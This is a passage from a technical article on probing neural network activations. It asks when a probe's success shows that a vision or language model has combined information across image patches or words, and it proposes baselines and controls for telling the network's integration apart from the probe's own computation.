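In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to this design. Their images contain simple objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours, giving 256 kinds of object. Two objects count as the same only if they match in both shape and colour. The team aligned the objects with the patches that the transformer divides an image into, so each object fills four patches of its own in the main model. They also redrew the colour noise for every image so that the model cannot compare individual pixels. The training, validation and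 test sets each contain 3,200 "same" and 3,200 "different" images.

The main model is CLIP, a 12-layer image transformer that first learned to match pictures with captions. Lepori and colleagues trained it further on two tasks. In the easier one, it judges whether two objects are the same. In the harder one, it judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning both "same" or both "different". It got 98.3% of the test images right.

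The probe predicts the relation within one pair of the harder task. By the rates the paper gives, both pairs are "same" in a quarter of the images and the two relations differ in half of them, so one pair's relation gives no information about the model's final answer. This makes it a good target, because a probe that succeeds cannot just be reading the model's output.

Even with this balance, a network that compared colours and ignored shapes could judge about 97% of pairs correctly, because two different objects chosen at random share a colour in only 15 cases out of 255. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the network compares the objects, but not that it compares both properties. In a separate experiment, the team took objects that differed only in colour, or only in shape, and replaced just that property inside the network's early layers. This changed the network's answer, so it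 does use both properties.

The probe is linear and reads what the paper calls "the collection of tokens" belonging to an object pair, eight patches in the main model. The paper does not specify how the probe combines them. Each of the probe's two outputs corresponds to one direction in the space of a single activation, so the patches evidently share weights, as they would if the probe averaged them or read each one separately. Either way the probe is additive, so its accuracy on separately encoded objects could be at most 75%. With 256 equally common kinds of object, the limit drops to about 62.5% unless the activations represent an object and its place jointly.

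The paper plots the accuracies but does not list the values. Accuracy reaches its ceiling around layer 5 (layers are numbered 0 to 11) and stays high in later layers. An additive probe could not reach this accuracy if the objects were still encoded separately.

The model's attention changes at about the same depth. For each layer, the team measured the largest share of attention that any head directs from one object's patches to the other object in its pair. In the harder task, this share peaks at layer 5. Attention within each object peaks earlier, at layer 3, and attention between the two pairs peaks later. Layer 5 is also where the success of the early colour and shape replacements falls to chance or below. By then, the model seems to have compared the objects and no longer seems to depend on their individual properties at those patches.

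Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information the probe had decoded. They added the probe's "different" direction to the activations of a matching pair, or its "same" direction to those of a non-matching pair, and checked whether the model's final answer changed to match. At layer 5 it reliably did. As a control, they added the direction that agreed with the pair's actual relation, which left the answer unchanged at every layer. This suggests that disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to flip the answers.

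In later layers the probe can still read the relation from the objects' patches, but adding the direction no longer changes the answer, so the model has stopped relying on the relation there. Lepori and colleagues suggest that processing moves to patches in the background. The probe curve alone would show no difference between layer 5 and layer 10.

A multi-position probe was reasonable here because the model could have stored the result of the comparison at any of the eight patches, and a single-position probe would have required guessing which one. Reading all eight had little downside, since the probe could not have made the comparison itself. The main weakness is that the paper describes no test on object pairs kept out of the probe's training. The direction test partly makes up for this, because one direction worked for pairs of many different objects.

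The results were similar for DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. Adding the directions worked much less well in the older DINO, in a model trained on the labelled ImageNet photographs, and in MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, even though these models were right on 88% to 93% of the harder task's test images. These models may represent sameness differently for different objects.

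### Probes that compare two patches

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether two patches in a photograph of an everyday scene belong to the same object. This label looks just as suitable, but their best probe can make the comparison itself because it multiplies the two patches' activations together.

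Each probe receives the activations $x$ and $y$ of two patches. Most of them compute one of the following scores and then convert it to a probability, while the pointwise probe's score already lies between 0 and 1:

| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear | $w \cdot x + w \cdot y + c$ |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sum_i w_i\, x_i\, y_i + c$ |
| Quadratic | $x^\top W y + c$, with $W$ symmetric |
| Pointwise | $p(x) \cdot p(y)$, where $p$ assigns each patch probabilities over object classes or individual objects |

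The linear probe is additive. The other three multiply something computed from one patch by something computed from the other. In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards and the linear probe was clearly worse. These are the quadratic probe's best results for four models of about the same size:

| Model | Best accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
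|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points | 0.78 |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 11.6 points | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 points | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 3.7 points | 0.13 |

The baseline is 72.6% because most pairs of patches belong to different objects. With such unbalanced labels, even the linear probe can gain some accuracy without any integration. Patches of sky or wall belong to large objects, so a pair of them is more likely than average to come from the same object, and a sum of local scores can use this.

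Li and colleagues' evidence supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the network represents whether two patches belong together. If every patch holds a code for its own object, and different objects have different codes, then $x^\top W y$ is large for patches of the same object and small otherwise, even if the network never compared the patches. An image in their setup has 1,369 patches and therefore 936,396 pairs, so it would be strange for the network to store a result for each pair. Codes that a later computation can match would take far less space, and Li and colleagues' own account of the mechanism describes such codes.

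The network may well have to integrate information to give patches of the same object matching codes. A car's wheel looks nothing like its door, so if their activations carry matching codes, one explanation is that the network has brought information from the rest of the car into each patch's activations. The probe's accuracy would then be indirect evidence of integration within an object. Simpler explanations are also possible, since each patch could be recognisable as part of a car on its own, or the two could be close together.

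A quadratic probe can measure closeness from separately encoded positions. Suppose each activation contains the cosine and sine of the patch's horizontal coordinate, $s$ for one patch and $t$ for the other, multiplied by some constant $\omega$. Then

$$\cos\omega s\,\cos\omega t + \sin\omega s\,\sin\omega t = \cos\omega(s-t),$$

which is largest when the two coordinates are equal and decreases as they move apart, up to half a period. The left side is exactly the kind of product the probe computes. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so such a probe would beat the baseline without any information about objects.

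Li and colleagues did not test pairs matched for distance in the image. Their "distance-based baseline" sets one threshold on what they call patch embedding distance, apparently the distance between activations. It reaches 77.16%, more than the quadratic probe achieved on MAE.

The paper's other evidence makes it unlikely that closeness or local appearance explains everything. In DINOv2, accuracy rises through the middle layers and peaks late, whereas position and colour are available from the start. DINOv2 also beat MAE by 14 points, although all the models divided the images into the same patches and had the same form of probe. If the probe alone were responsible for the accuracy, it should have performed about equally well on each model. So the activations differ, and it is reasonable to attribute the difference to better object codes. But neither result shows that the network compared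 the codes, because a probe that compares them itself also improves when the codes do.

To rule out recognition by class, Li and colleagues built a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe's scores separated the identical cars. In later layers, the scores grouped the cars together, as if the network had switched to grouping patches by class. The paper proves that without position information, attention would give identical patches identical outputs, so the codes for the two cars must depend on where the cars are. But a probe could separate the cars by position alone, so the result doesn't show that the network has grouped each car's patches.

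A related analysis has the same problem. The team placed four identical cars so that the grid divided each in the same way. They then subtracted one car's activations from those of each other car, patch by patch, and found that the differences formed three separate clusters. They interpret the clusters as evidence of distinct object codes. But for any two cars, the displacement between matching patches is the same for every patch. If the activations represented position roughly linearly, the differences would form clusters even in a network that did not represent cars.

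Li and colleagues also disrupted the codes at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large by isolating the part of each activation that the quadratic probe uses and shuffling it among the patches of an image. When they retrained a simple classifier to outline the individual objects, the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The network's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing this part of the activation with its average over the true object instead raised the overlap to 37.0%, but this increase is hard to interpret because the averaging uses the correct outlines and so gives the classifier part of the answer. The decrease is better evidence that this part of the activation carries useful information, although shuffling also displaces anything else stored there. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

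A later attention head could match the codes, since attention scores are also products of two activations. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the trained matrix with the next layer's attention weights, which recovered less than the trained quadratic probe did. The probe's scores correlated weakly with the next layer's attention, at 0.16 and 0.20 in the two layers shown. The network probably uses the codes to some extent, but the trained probe compares them better than the attention layer does.

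### Identical shapes close together

*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) used the same quadratic probe on images that offer fewer shortcuts. Each image shows two identical blobs of the same colour, so two patches of one blob look no more alike than patches of different blobs. The blobs are only 5 to 12 pixels apart, and same-blob and different-blob pairs are about equally common, which makes closeness a less reliable guide to whether two patches belong together. The probe's best accuracy was 98.7% on DINOv2 and 99.0% on MAE. MAE's poor result on photographs therefore doesn't mean that it lacks object codes in general, though this test used a smaller version of the model and a much simpler task.

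They then tested the probe on two scrambled versions of the images. In one, they rotated each blob's patches in place, and in the other, they shuffled the patches among the positions the blob occupied. Both break up the outline but leave each blob in the same positions. Across seven models, accuracy on the easier of the two versions was still 81% to 87%. Much of the probe's success therefore does not require an intact outline and may come from position.

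The remaining gap of 6 to 12 points may arise because the codes depend on whether an outline continues from one patch to the next. Continuity depends on both patches, and rotating or moving them leaves their individual contents almost unchanged. If the codes depend on continuity, the network must have combined information from neighbouring patches. Some of the gap may instead arise because the probe trained only on intact images, so the scrambled ones were unfamiliar. Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads that respond to continuous outlines, and disabling these heads often hurt accuracy on intact blobs more than on scrambled ones. They call these results preliminary.

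### Features that belong to one object

A label can also describe a combination of features without requiring information from separate regions. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated images with 18 objects in various colours and shapes and trained probes to predict which of the 64 possible colour-and-shape combinations were present. Always answering "absent" is right 71.9% of the time. They compared probes on DINOv2's summary token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image, with an attention probe that reads all the patches and multiplies features of the result.

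The best probe on the summary token removed 64.4% of the baseline's errors, reaching about 90% accuracy. The attention probe removed 96.8%, reaching about 99%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the patches encode binding almost perfectly and that the summary token encodes less than half of it, measured in bits. Both conclusions are reasonable as claims about what a probe can recover. However, a red square's colour and shape are in the same place, so the attention probe only has to find one patch that represents both red and square. Its success doesn't require any patch to hold information about two objects. The summary token result does show integration across the image, because one activation carries information about many separate objects.

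Their data split is a useful model for held-out tests. No selection of colours and shapes appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, but a probe for "red square" still sees red squares during training. The team also built a probe with separate weights for each colour and each shape, such as "red" and "square", which it shares across all 64 combinations. This probe removed 57.7% of the errors, compared with 63.0% for the same kind of probe without sharing. A probe like this could be tested on combinations that never occurred in training.

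### XORs that the network has no reason to compute

The debate around *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* shows why an additive probe can clearly exceed the limit on a balanced label even if the network has not learned to compare the two regions.

The post describes experiments in which LLaMA-2-13B read true and false statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Linear probes took as input the layer 14 activation at the final full stop, a single position that can draw on the whole statement. They classified with near-perfect accuracy whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. This is an XOR, and there's no obvious reason for a language model to compute it. The result was the same for other unrelated pairs of features, such as whether one word was "true"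 or "false" and whether the next was "banana" or "shed".

To test whether any large network would produce such XORs by accident, the post's author shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices. Probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not", but the XOR probe no longer beat 75% accuracy, which a simple OR rule reaches. In this experiment, then, the XOR depended on what the model had learned. Networks with random weights can still produce a decodable XOR in some cases. Another participant in the discussion passed artificial data through small random networks, and the XOR became decodable only when the input contained many copies of each bit.

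The algebra shows how little it takes. Let $a$ and $b$ be two bits that a position already represents, and suppose one neuron there computes

$$n = \max(0,\; a + b - \tfrac12).$$

Although nobody designed this neuron to compare the bits, $3a + 3b - 4n$ is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ, so a linear probe can read off the XOR exactly. Almost any neuron will do if its response to both bits together differs from the sum of its responses to each. If this difference is $\kappa$ (here 0.5), the probe needs a weight of size $2/\kappa$ on the neuron, so a small $\kappa$ requires a large weight, which also amplifies the noise. This fits the post's observation that the XORs account for much less of the variation in the activations than the original features do.

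Participants in the discussion proposed other explanations. Two features may compete for the same attention heads, so that the model represents one slightly differently when the other is present, which would be enough for a probe to detect their XOR. The XORs may also be useful to the model. Given $a$, $b$ and their XOR, later layers can compute every other yes-or-no function of the two bits by addition, so the model may compute many XORs early in case they are useful later. The effect is not universal. In the small model Pythia-70m, one participant got above 75% accuracy on the XOR only at the last layer and at one stage of training. Another tried a similar test on a different model and got at most 75% on the XOR, with over 90% for each feature separately.

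In all these cases the network integrates information in the sense used here, because one activation depends on both parts of the input. But none of them gives evidence that the network learned this comparison or uses it. Researchers can make an accidental result less likely in several ways.

The simplest approach is to use many values. A table of labels for $K$ values per region has $K^2$ entries. Sums of the form $f(a) + g(b)$ account for $2K-1$ degrees of freedom, and the remaining $(K-1)^2$ must come from joint dependence on $a$ and $b$. For two bits, that remainder is 1, which a single neuron can supply by accident. For the 256 kinds of object in Lepori and colleagues' experiment, it is 65,025. This count is only a rough guide, because a probe only needs to get the sign of each score right and sameness is a very regular pattern. But random interactions are unlikely to produce that pattern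 for values the probe has never seen, which is another reason to hold some values out.

A control label is also easy to add. A researcher can train the same probe on the same images to decode an XOR that is irrelevant to the task, such as whether either the first object is red or the second is round, but not both. If the probe decodes this as well and as early as it decodes "same or different", its success on "same or different" is not evidence of a special comparison. Lepori and colleagues did not report such a control. Their case for a learned comparison rests on the direction test, in which changing the represented relation at layer 5 changed the model's answer.

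## Measuring how well the probe does when the network has combined nothing

With a suitable label and an additive probe, a researcher can calculate how well the probe could do if the network had combined nothing. Often this isn't possible, because sums of local scores can predict the property of interest, such as whether a photograph shows a bicycle, or because the probe needs several attention heads or a hidden layer. The researcher can then measure the probe's own contribution by training the same kind of probe on something in which the network has combined nothing. Only the improvement over that baseline is evidence that the network combined information.

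Most baselines remove more than the network's combining of information across regions. If a baseline also removes the network's processing of each region by itself, its score will be too low, and a network that has only recognised each region better will seem to have combined them. The baselines below are ordered from the crudest to one that removes only the combining.

### Raw input

The simplest baseline is the same probe trained directly on the pixels or tokens. Researchers have also used this baseline with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. If the baseline does as well as a probe on a later layer, the later probe's success is not evidence that the network combined the information. For example, a mean-pooled probe on the pixels of the noiseless lamp images already detects "both on" perfectly.

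Testing a probe on the raw input can also reveal labels that sound structural but aren't. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small sequence models to track how deeply nested each position in a string of brackets is. This depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, which Jiang confirmed at 17,844 positions without an error. A probe that reads the whole raw string could therefore compute the depth by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. Jiang's probes read one position at a time, so the transformer had to combine the counts itself, and it had done so after the first of its four layers. This shows only that the transformer could count. In a follow-up, Jiang probed which brackets were open, at positions where the count doesn't help.

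We can conclude much less from a low score on the raw input. In the earlier lamp example, accuracy on "both on" rose by 17 points only because later layers represented each lamp more cleanly. A researcher who subtracted the raw-input baseline would wrongly attribute that rise to the network combining information. The error would be even larger on photographs, because a linear probe on pixels can recognise almost nothing.

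### Averaged word vectors

For text, researchers can use word vectors as a better baseline. A word vector is a list of numbers for a word, learned from large amounts of text and identical in every sentence. It reflects much of the word's meaning and grammar but holds no information from the rest of the sentence. The embedding layer of a language model, before any attention, provides the same kind of baseline.

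Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, showed how much an average of such vectors can reveal. They built ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, and used them to compare averaged word vectors with several sentence-encoding networks. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on eight of the tasks, in percent. The network in the table is an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and then takes the maximum of each coordinate over all positions.

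| Task | Always the same answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 81.9 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.3 | 81.7 | 86.3 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 63.1 | 68.8 | 80.5 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 45.7 |
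| Two neighbouring words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| One word replaced by another | 50.0 | 50.3 | 73.0 | 69.9 |
| Two clauses swapped | 50.0 | 52.7 | 69.1 | 71.8 |

A probe can often identify the main verb's tense without finding the main verb because, as Conneau and colleagues point out, most verbs in a sentence share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common one. The corresponding figures for subjects and objects were 75.9% and 78.7%. The average tracks the majority. The trained network did no better than the average on tense, so its 87.8% accuracy is no evidence that it had found the main verb.

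The average fails when order matters, since swapping two words leaves it unchanged. Swapped clauses and replaced words also stayed near chance.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, extended the word-vector baseline. One of their tasks, for example, was to decide whether "Obama" and "the former president" refer to the same person in a given text. Their probe takes an attention-weighted average within each phrase, joins the two averages and applies a small neural network, so it can compare the phrases itself. They therefore trained the same probe on each model's context-free word vectors. The language models of the time improved on this baseline substantially for syntax and much less for meaning. A second baseline added a small convolutional network that gave the probe access to one or two words on either side, so any improvement over it has to come from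 something other than nearby words.

These baselines can still be too low, because a language model may represent each phrase better without using the other phrase. For example, it can combine "former" and "president" to represent what kind of person the phrase describes. The probe then compares the two phrases more accurately, even if no information has passed between them.

Averaging also removes word order, which activations at a layer usually retain. The 50.8% score on swapped words therefore underestimates what a probe could achieve using separately encoded words and their positions. In the same study, a simple classifier that counted pairs of adjacent words reached 63.8% without a network.

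### Untrained networks

A researcher can also probe a copy of the network with random weights. This keeps the architecture, the number of activations and the receptive fields, and removes only what the network learned. The LLaMA-2 model with shuffled weights in the debate over XORs was one such baseline.

An untrained network still mixes regions, because random convolutions and random attention also carry information between positions. Conneau and colleagues found that an untrained LSTM detected swapped words with 70.3% accuracy, almost as well as the trained one and far better than the averaged word vectors. The gap between a trained and an untrained network shows what learning added. Both networks here combine neighbouring words, so the small gap between them doesn't show that the trained network combines little.

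Using only the untrained network's final states, instead of the maximum over positions, also lowered accuracy on swapped words sharply, to 52.2%. A swap probably produces an unusual activation nearby, which the maximum can pick up anywhere in the sentence.

The 73% on replaced words is harder to trust. The untrained network labelled 83% of the sentences it was checked on as modified, and Conneau and colleagues found no clear reason for its errors. A classifier based on single words scored 38%, well below chance, which suggests the training and test sentences differ systematically.

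Random weights can also make a baseline too low by scrambling the content of each region. When the task was to tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, a probe reached 91.6% accuracy on averaged word vectors and 17.1% on an untrained convolutional network. If a probe on such a network fails to relate two words, it may be because the probe can't identify them.

Trained and random weights differ in many ways at once, so Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, copied one property of the trained weights at a time onto a random layer. They measured how well a decoder could use a convolutional layer's output at one position to reconstruct the input patch that produced it. Copying the directions in which the trained weights act (their singular vectors) improved reconstruction over fully random weights in 11 of 13 models. Copying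 the strengths of those directions (the singular values) tended to make it worse. Because each reconstruction involves a single patch, the experiment doesn't test whether the network combines distant regions. But the same controls could help explain a gap between trained and untrained networks in a study that does test this.

### Separately encoded activations

An ideal baseline would keep everything the trained network computes within each region and remove only what depends on both regions. The definition of separate encoding suggests two ways to build one.

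The first method is to isolate the regions. The researcher runs the network on the left region with the right one blanked out, and records the activations at the left region's positions. A second run does the reverse. The researcher then joins the two recordings, attaches the label of the original input and trains a new probe on the result. In a transformer, the researcher can instead keep the whole input and set the attention between the two regions to zero in every layer up to the probed one. The researcher must also block indirect routes, because a background patch that attends to one region can pass information from that region to the other.

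Isolation produces unnatural activations. The network may never have seen a half-empty image in training, and blocking some attention makes the remaining attention weights grow. Each region may then become harder to decode for reasons unrelated to combining information. Suppose a probe can decode each lamp with 95% accuracy in the intact network and 88% in isolation. A probe with a hidden layer that compares the two decoded bits would score 90.5% on "same or different" in the intact network and 78.9% in isolation. The 11.6-point drop would look like integration even though the network has combined nothing. Researchers who isolate regions should therefore always check how well they can decode each region alone.

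The second method avoids this problem by taking each region's activations from a different complete input:

1. Assign every position that the probe reads to one of the two regions.
2. For each original input, keep the left region and the background and draw new content for the right region. Run the network and record the activations at the left region's positions.
3. Keep the right region and the background of the original input and draw new content for the left region. Run the network again and record the activations at the right region's positions.
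4. Join the two recordings in their original arrangement and attach the original label.
5. Train a new probe of the same design on these joined activations, with the same amount of data and the same settings, and test it on joined activations from new inputs.

Suppose the left lamp is on and the right one is off, so the label is "different". The left lamp's activations come from an image where it is on and the right lamp is random. The right lamp's activations come from a separate image where it is off and the left lamp is random. If the network has stored the result of comparing the two lamps in either image, that result depends on a random lamp and carries no information about this label.

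The new content must follow the same distribution as in the original data, given the region that stays. For example, if half of the original pairs match, half of the altered pairs must match too. Replacing the content this way removes only the connection between the regions. The activations in each region keep exactly the same distribution as in the intact network, so each region is exactly as easy to decode by itself.

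Keeping the background fixed matters because a shared factor such as lighting can affect both regions in the same way. A probe might use that similarity, which would be lost if the two halves of a joined recording had different lighting. The network may also store its result in background positions. The researcher can include these by assigning them to one of the regions and taking them from the same run as that region. A left-to-right language model needs one run fewer, because the earlier phrase's activations cannot depend on the later phrase. The new phrase has to contain as many tokens as the old one so that the positions line up.

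This method needs inputs whose regions can be changed independently. That is often impractical with ordinary photographs, where isolating the regions may be the only option.

### Reading the gap

Suppose a network processes noisy images of the two lamps, and a probe with a hidden layer predicts whether the lamps match. A probe on the raw pixels can decode each lamp with 80% accuracy. From layer 6 on, the network also stores, at the right lamp's position, whether the lamps match, and the probe reads this correctly 97% of the time.

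| Layer | Each lamp alone | Raw-input baseline | Separate-region baseline | Intact network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| 4 | 95% | 68% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 6 | 95% | 68% | 90.5% | 97% |

The first evidence that the network itself compares the lamps is the 6.5-point gap from the separate-region baseline at layer 6. With 1,000 test images in each condition, the standard error of that gap is about 1.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The baseline shows that through layer 4 the probe did all the comparing, from increasingly reliable bits. Measured against the raw input instead, the network would seem to have started comparing the lamps by layer 2 and to have made most of its progress by layer 4.

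A clear gap in the second method means that at least some activations depend on more than their own region. If none did, replacing the other region would leave them unchanged and the two conditions would be identical. A researcher can check for this dependence without a probe by comparing the activations directly. But in a transformer, almost any change to one region slightly alters the activations elsewhere, so the probe is still needed to show that the change matters for the property.

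The gap doesn't show that the network has computed the label. Suppose attention only copies the left lamp's bit to the right lamp's position. The probe then gets two noisy readings of that bit from the intact network, but only one from the joined activations. It may do better on the intact network because it can decode the left lamp more reliably. This copying still counts as integration, since one position now depends on both lamps, but the network hasn't compared them.

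Finding no gap is often uninformative. If the probe can decode both lamps perfectly, it scores 100% in both conditions, whether or not the network has combined anything. A weaker probe leaves room for a gap. On a balanced "same or different" task, for example, an additive probe can score at most 75% when the network has combined nothing. But an additive probe may also fail to read a result that the network has stored in a complicated form, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much the network has combined.

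### Contour detection with small receptive fields

Another way to prevent a network from combining regions is to build it with small receptive fields. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) did this in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, a study of how networks detect lines made of separate pieces. Their images contain 256 small striped patches on a 16 by 16 grid. In half of the images, 12 of the patches line up along a path, and in the other half, the patches in those positions have random orientations.

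A linear classifier trained on the flattened output of an AlexNet layer is a concatenated probe. On an untrained AlexNet, the probe's accuracy at detecting contours never exceeded 60% at any layer. On an AlexNet trained to recognise objects, it peaked at 68%. When the whole network was trained together with the classifier to detect contours, accuracy reached 94.3%.

To find out why, they built versions of AlexNet called PinholeNets, with the same number of layers and channels but much smaller receptive fields. After training each one on contours, they obtained these results with the classifier attached to the last convolutional layer:

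| Receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 11 pixels | 52.3% |
| 17 pixels | 57.0% |
| 31 pixels | 61.8% |
| 33 pixels | 70.7% |
| 195 pixels (AlexNet) | 88.8% |

The striped patches are about 16 pixels wide and 32 pixels apart. In the first PinholeNet, the receptive field at each position covers at most part of one patch, so the network is close to a separate-region baseline in which each patch is a region. The linear classifier takes input from every position and still barely beats chance. This result is informative because single patches could contain a cue. Each path starts 64 pixels from the centre and initially heads towards it, so patches on gentle curves tend to point along lines through the centre. A sum of local scores could use this cue, but the trained classifier evidently gained very little from it.

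With receptive fields of 31 or 33 pixels, one position can cover parts of two neighbouring patches. The network can then detect that they line up, and the classifier can add up such pairs across the image. A PinholeNet scored slightly above the object-recognition network's 68% with no receptive field larger than 33 pixels, although it had the advantage of training on contours.

The results make it unlikely that the linear classifier assembled contours from single patches, but they do not rule out that it combined longer pieces. The centres of the first and last patch on a nearly straight path are about 350 pixels apart, so a receptive field of 195 pixels covers only about half of it. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the network has apparently joined several neighbouring patches, but the classifier can still add up evidence from different stretches of the contour.

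PinholeNets are also different networks with different weights, so part of the gap could have other causes. Doshi and colleagues ruled out a difference in object recognition by testing an AlexNet trained for half as long, which recognised objects about as well as the PinholeNets but still reached 89.3% on contours. The finer grid of the PinholeNets' last layer could also contribute, because it gives the classifier more weights to fit from 4,992 training images.

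Doshi and colleagues also trained the PinholeNets with two fully connected layers before the classifier. These layers take input from the whole image and can in principle compare distant patches, but the two networks with the smallest receptive fields still did poorly. Such a baseline therefore measures what a probe learned to do from the available data, which may be less than it could do with ideal weights.

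### Why control tasks do not test for combining

Many researchers check their probes with control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a text is a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary receives one of the 45 types at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

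Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on a language model got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control. The second probe's high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about the language model, since the probe could have memorised much of the task.

Each random label in this control task depends on a single word, so a probe has nothing to combine. Extending the control to two regions doesn't help much. Suppose each region separately encodes a number from 1 to 16. An additive probe can predict perfectly whether the left number is at least as large as the right one. If each of the 256 pairs is instead given a random label, a least-squares fit gets about 64% of them right, even on the pairs it was trained on, because sums of the form $f(a) + g(b)$ have only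 31 degrees of freedom. The probe's selectivity is therefore about 36 points, higher than that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, although the probe did all of the combining itself.

When a probe reads several positions, the activations may encode only the separate facts from which the probe computes the property. The claim by Barez and colleagues that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property therefore doesn't hold for such a probe.

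Another criticism, from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), is that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily the activations reveal which word is present, not only on the probe.

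Some newer controls test whether a probe relies on position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would produce the correct answer when inserted into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. To test this, they trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the control probes had an average AUC of 0.552, compared with 0.836 for the real ones, so position explains little of the result. A similar control would be useful for probes that compare two image patches, where distance alone can predict the label.

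Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a control that tests more directly whether the model does the computation. They trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, then probed it for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. If the model stored only a record of the commands and the probe worked out their effects, a new probe should learn the effects equally well when the commands are given different meanings. Probes for the alternative meanings were less accurate, which suggests that the model had worked out some of the effects itself.

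The same idea applies to two regions and requires no new recordings of activations. When the network encodes each lamp separately, a linear probe on the concatenated activations can compute "both on" and "left on, right off" equally well. If it decodes each lamp with 90% accuracy, it gets 90.5% on each label. If the network has also stored "both on" at one position, where the probe can read it with 97% accuracy, the probe's best possible accuracy is about 97.5% on "both on" and 92% on the other label. A difference like this is evidence that the network computed "both on". Equal scores are harder to interpret, since the network may have computed neither label or both.

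## Reading one position at a time

A researcher can also stop the probe from combining positions by giving it the activation at only one. If the probe then predicts the label better than is possible from a single region, the network must have moved information about the other region to that position. This holds however powerful the probe is, because it can't read the rest of the layer.

### Accuracy maps and one-region ceilings

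In the basic design, the researcher trains a separate probe for each position at each layer and tests it on new inputs. The accuracies for one layer form a map of the image or text. Some researchers instead train one probe per layer on activations from all positions, then report its accuracy at each position separately. Each prediction still uses a single activation, and the probe gets far more training data. But a shared probe only works across positions where the network stores the information in the same form. A summary token probably needs its own probe, because *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a normalisation step before attention brings the similarity between an image transformer's summary token and its patches close to zero.

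Researchers often compare these accuracies with chance, but they should use the one-region ceiling. If the left region has the value $a$ and the label is $y$, someone who sees only the left region can be right at most

$$\sum_a \max_y P(a, y)$$

of the time, by always giving the most common label for that value. The ceiling is this number or the one for the right region, whichever is higher.

Suppose a researcher balances the lamp images so that both lamps are on in half of them and each of the other three cases makes up a sixth. The left lamp is off in a third of the images, and the answer there is always "no". In the other two thirds, "yes" is right three times out of four. Answering "yes" whenever the left lamp is on, and "no" otherwise, is therefore right in $\tfrac13 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac56$ of the images. A probe could reach this 83% at a position that holds no information about the right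 lamp, so an accuracy of 80% would not show that the position has information about both lamps, even though it is well above the 50% expected by chance.

For a count, the natural measure is $R^2$, the share of the variance that a prediction explains. Let the count be the sum of $N$ independent regions, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and let a position hold information about $k$ of them. The best prediction adds up the $k$ known values and uses the average for the rest. The remaining error has variance $(N-k)\sigma^2$ out of a total of $N\sigma^2$, so

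$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{(N-k)\sigma^2}{N\sigma^2} = \frac{k}{N}.$$

A position that covers 4 of 16 regions can reach an $R^2$ of 0.25 without receiving anything from the other 12.

| Label | Without any information | One-region ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on, each on half the time | 75% | 75% |
| Both lamps on, balanced as above | 50% | 83% |
| Same or different, balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Left number larger, two different numbers from 1 to 10 | 50% | 78% |
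| Count over $N$ regions, $k$ of them known | $R^2 = 0$ | $R^2 = k/N$ |

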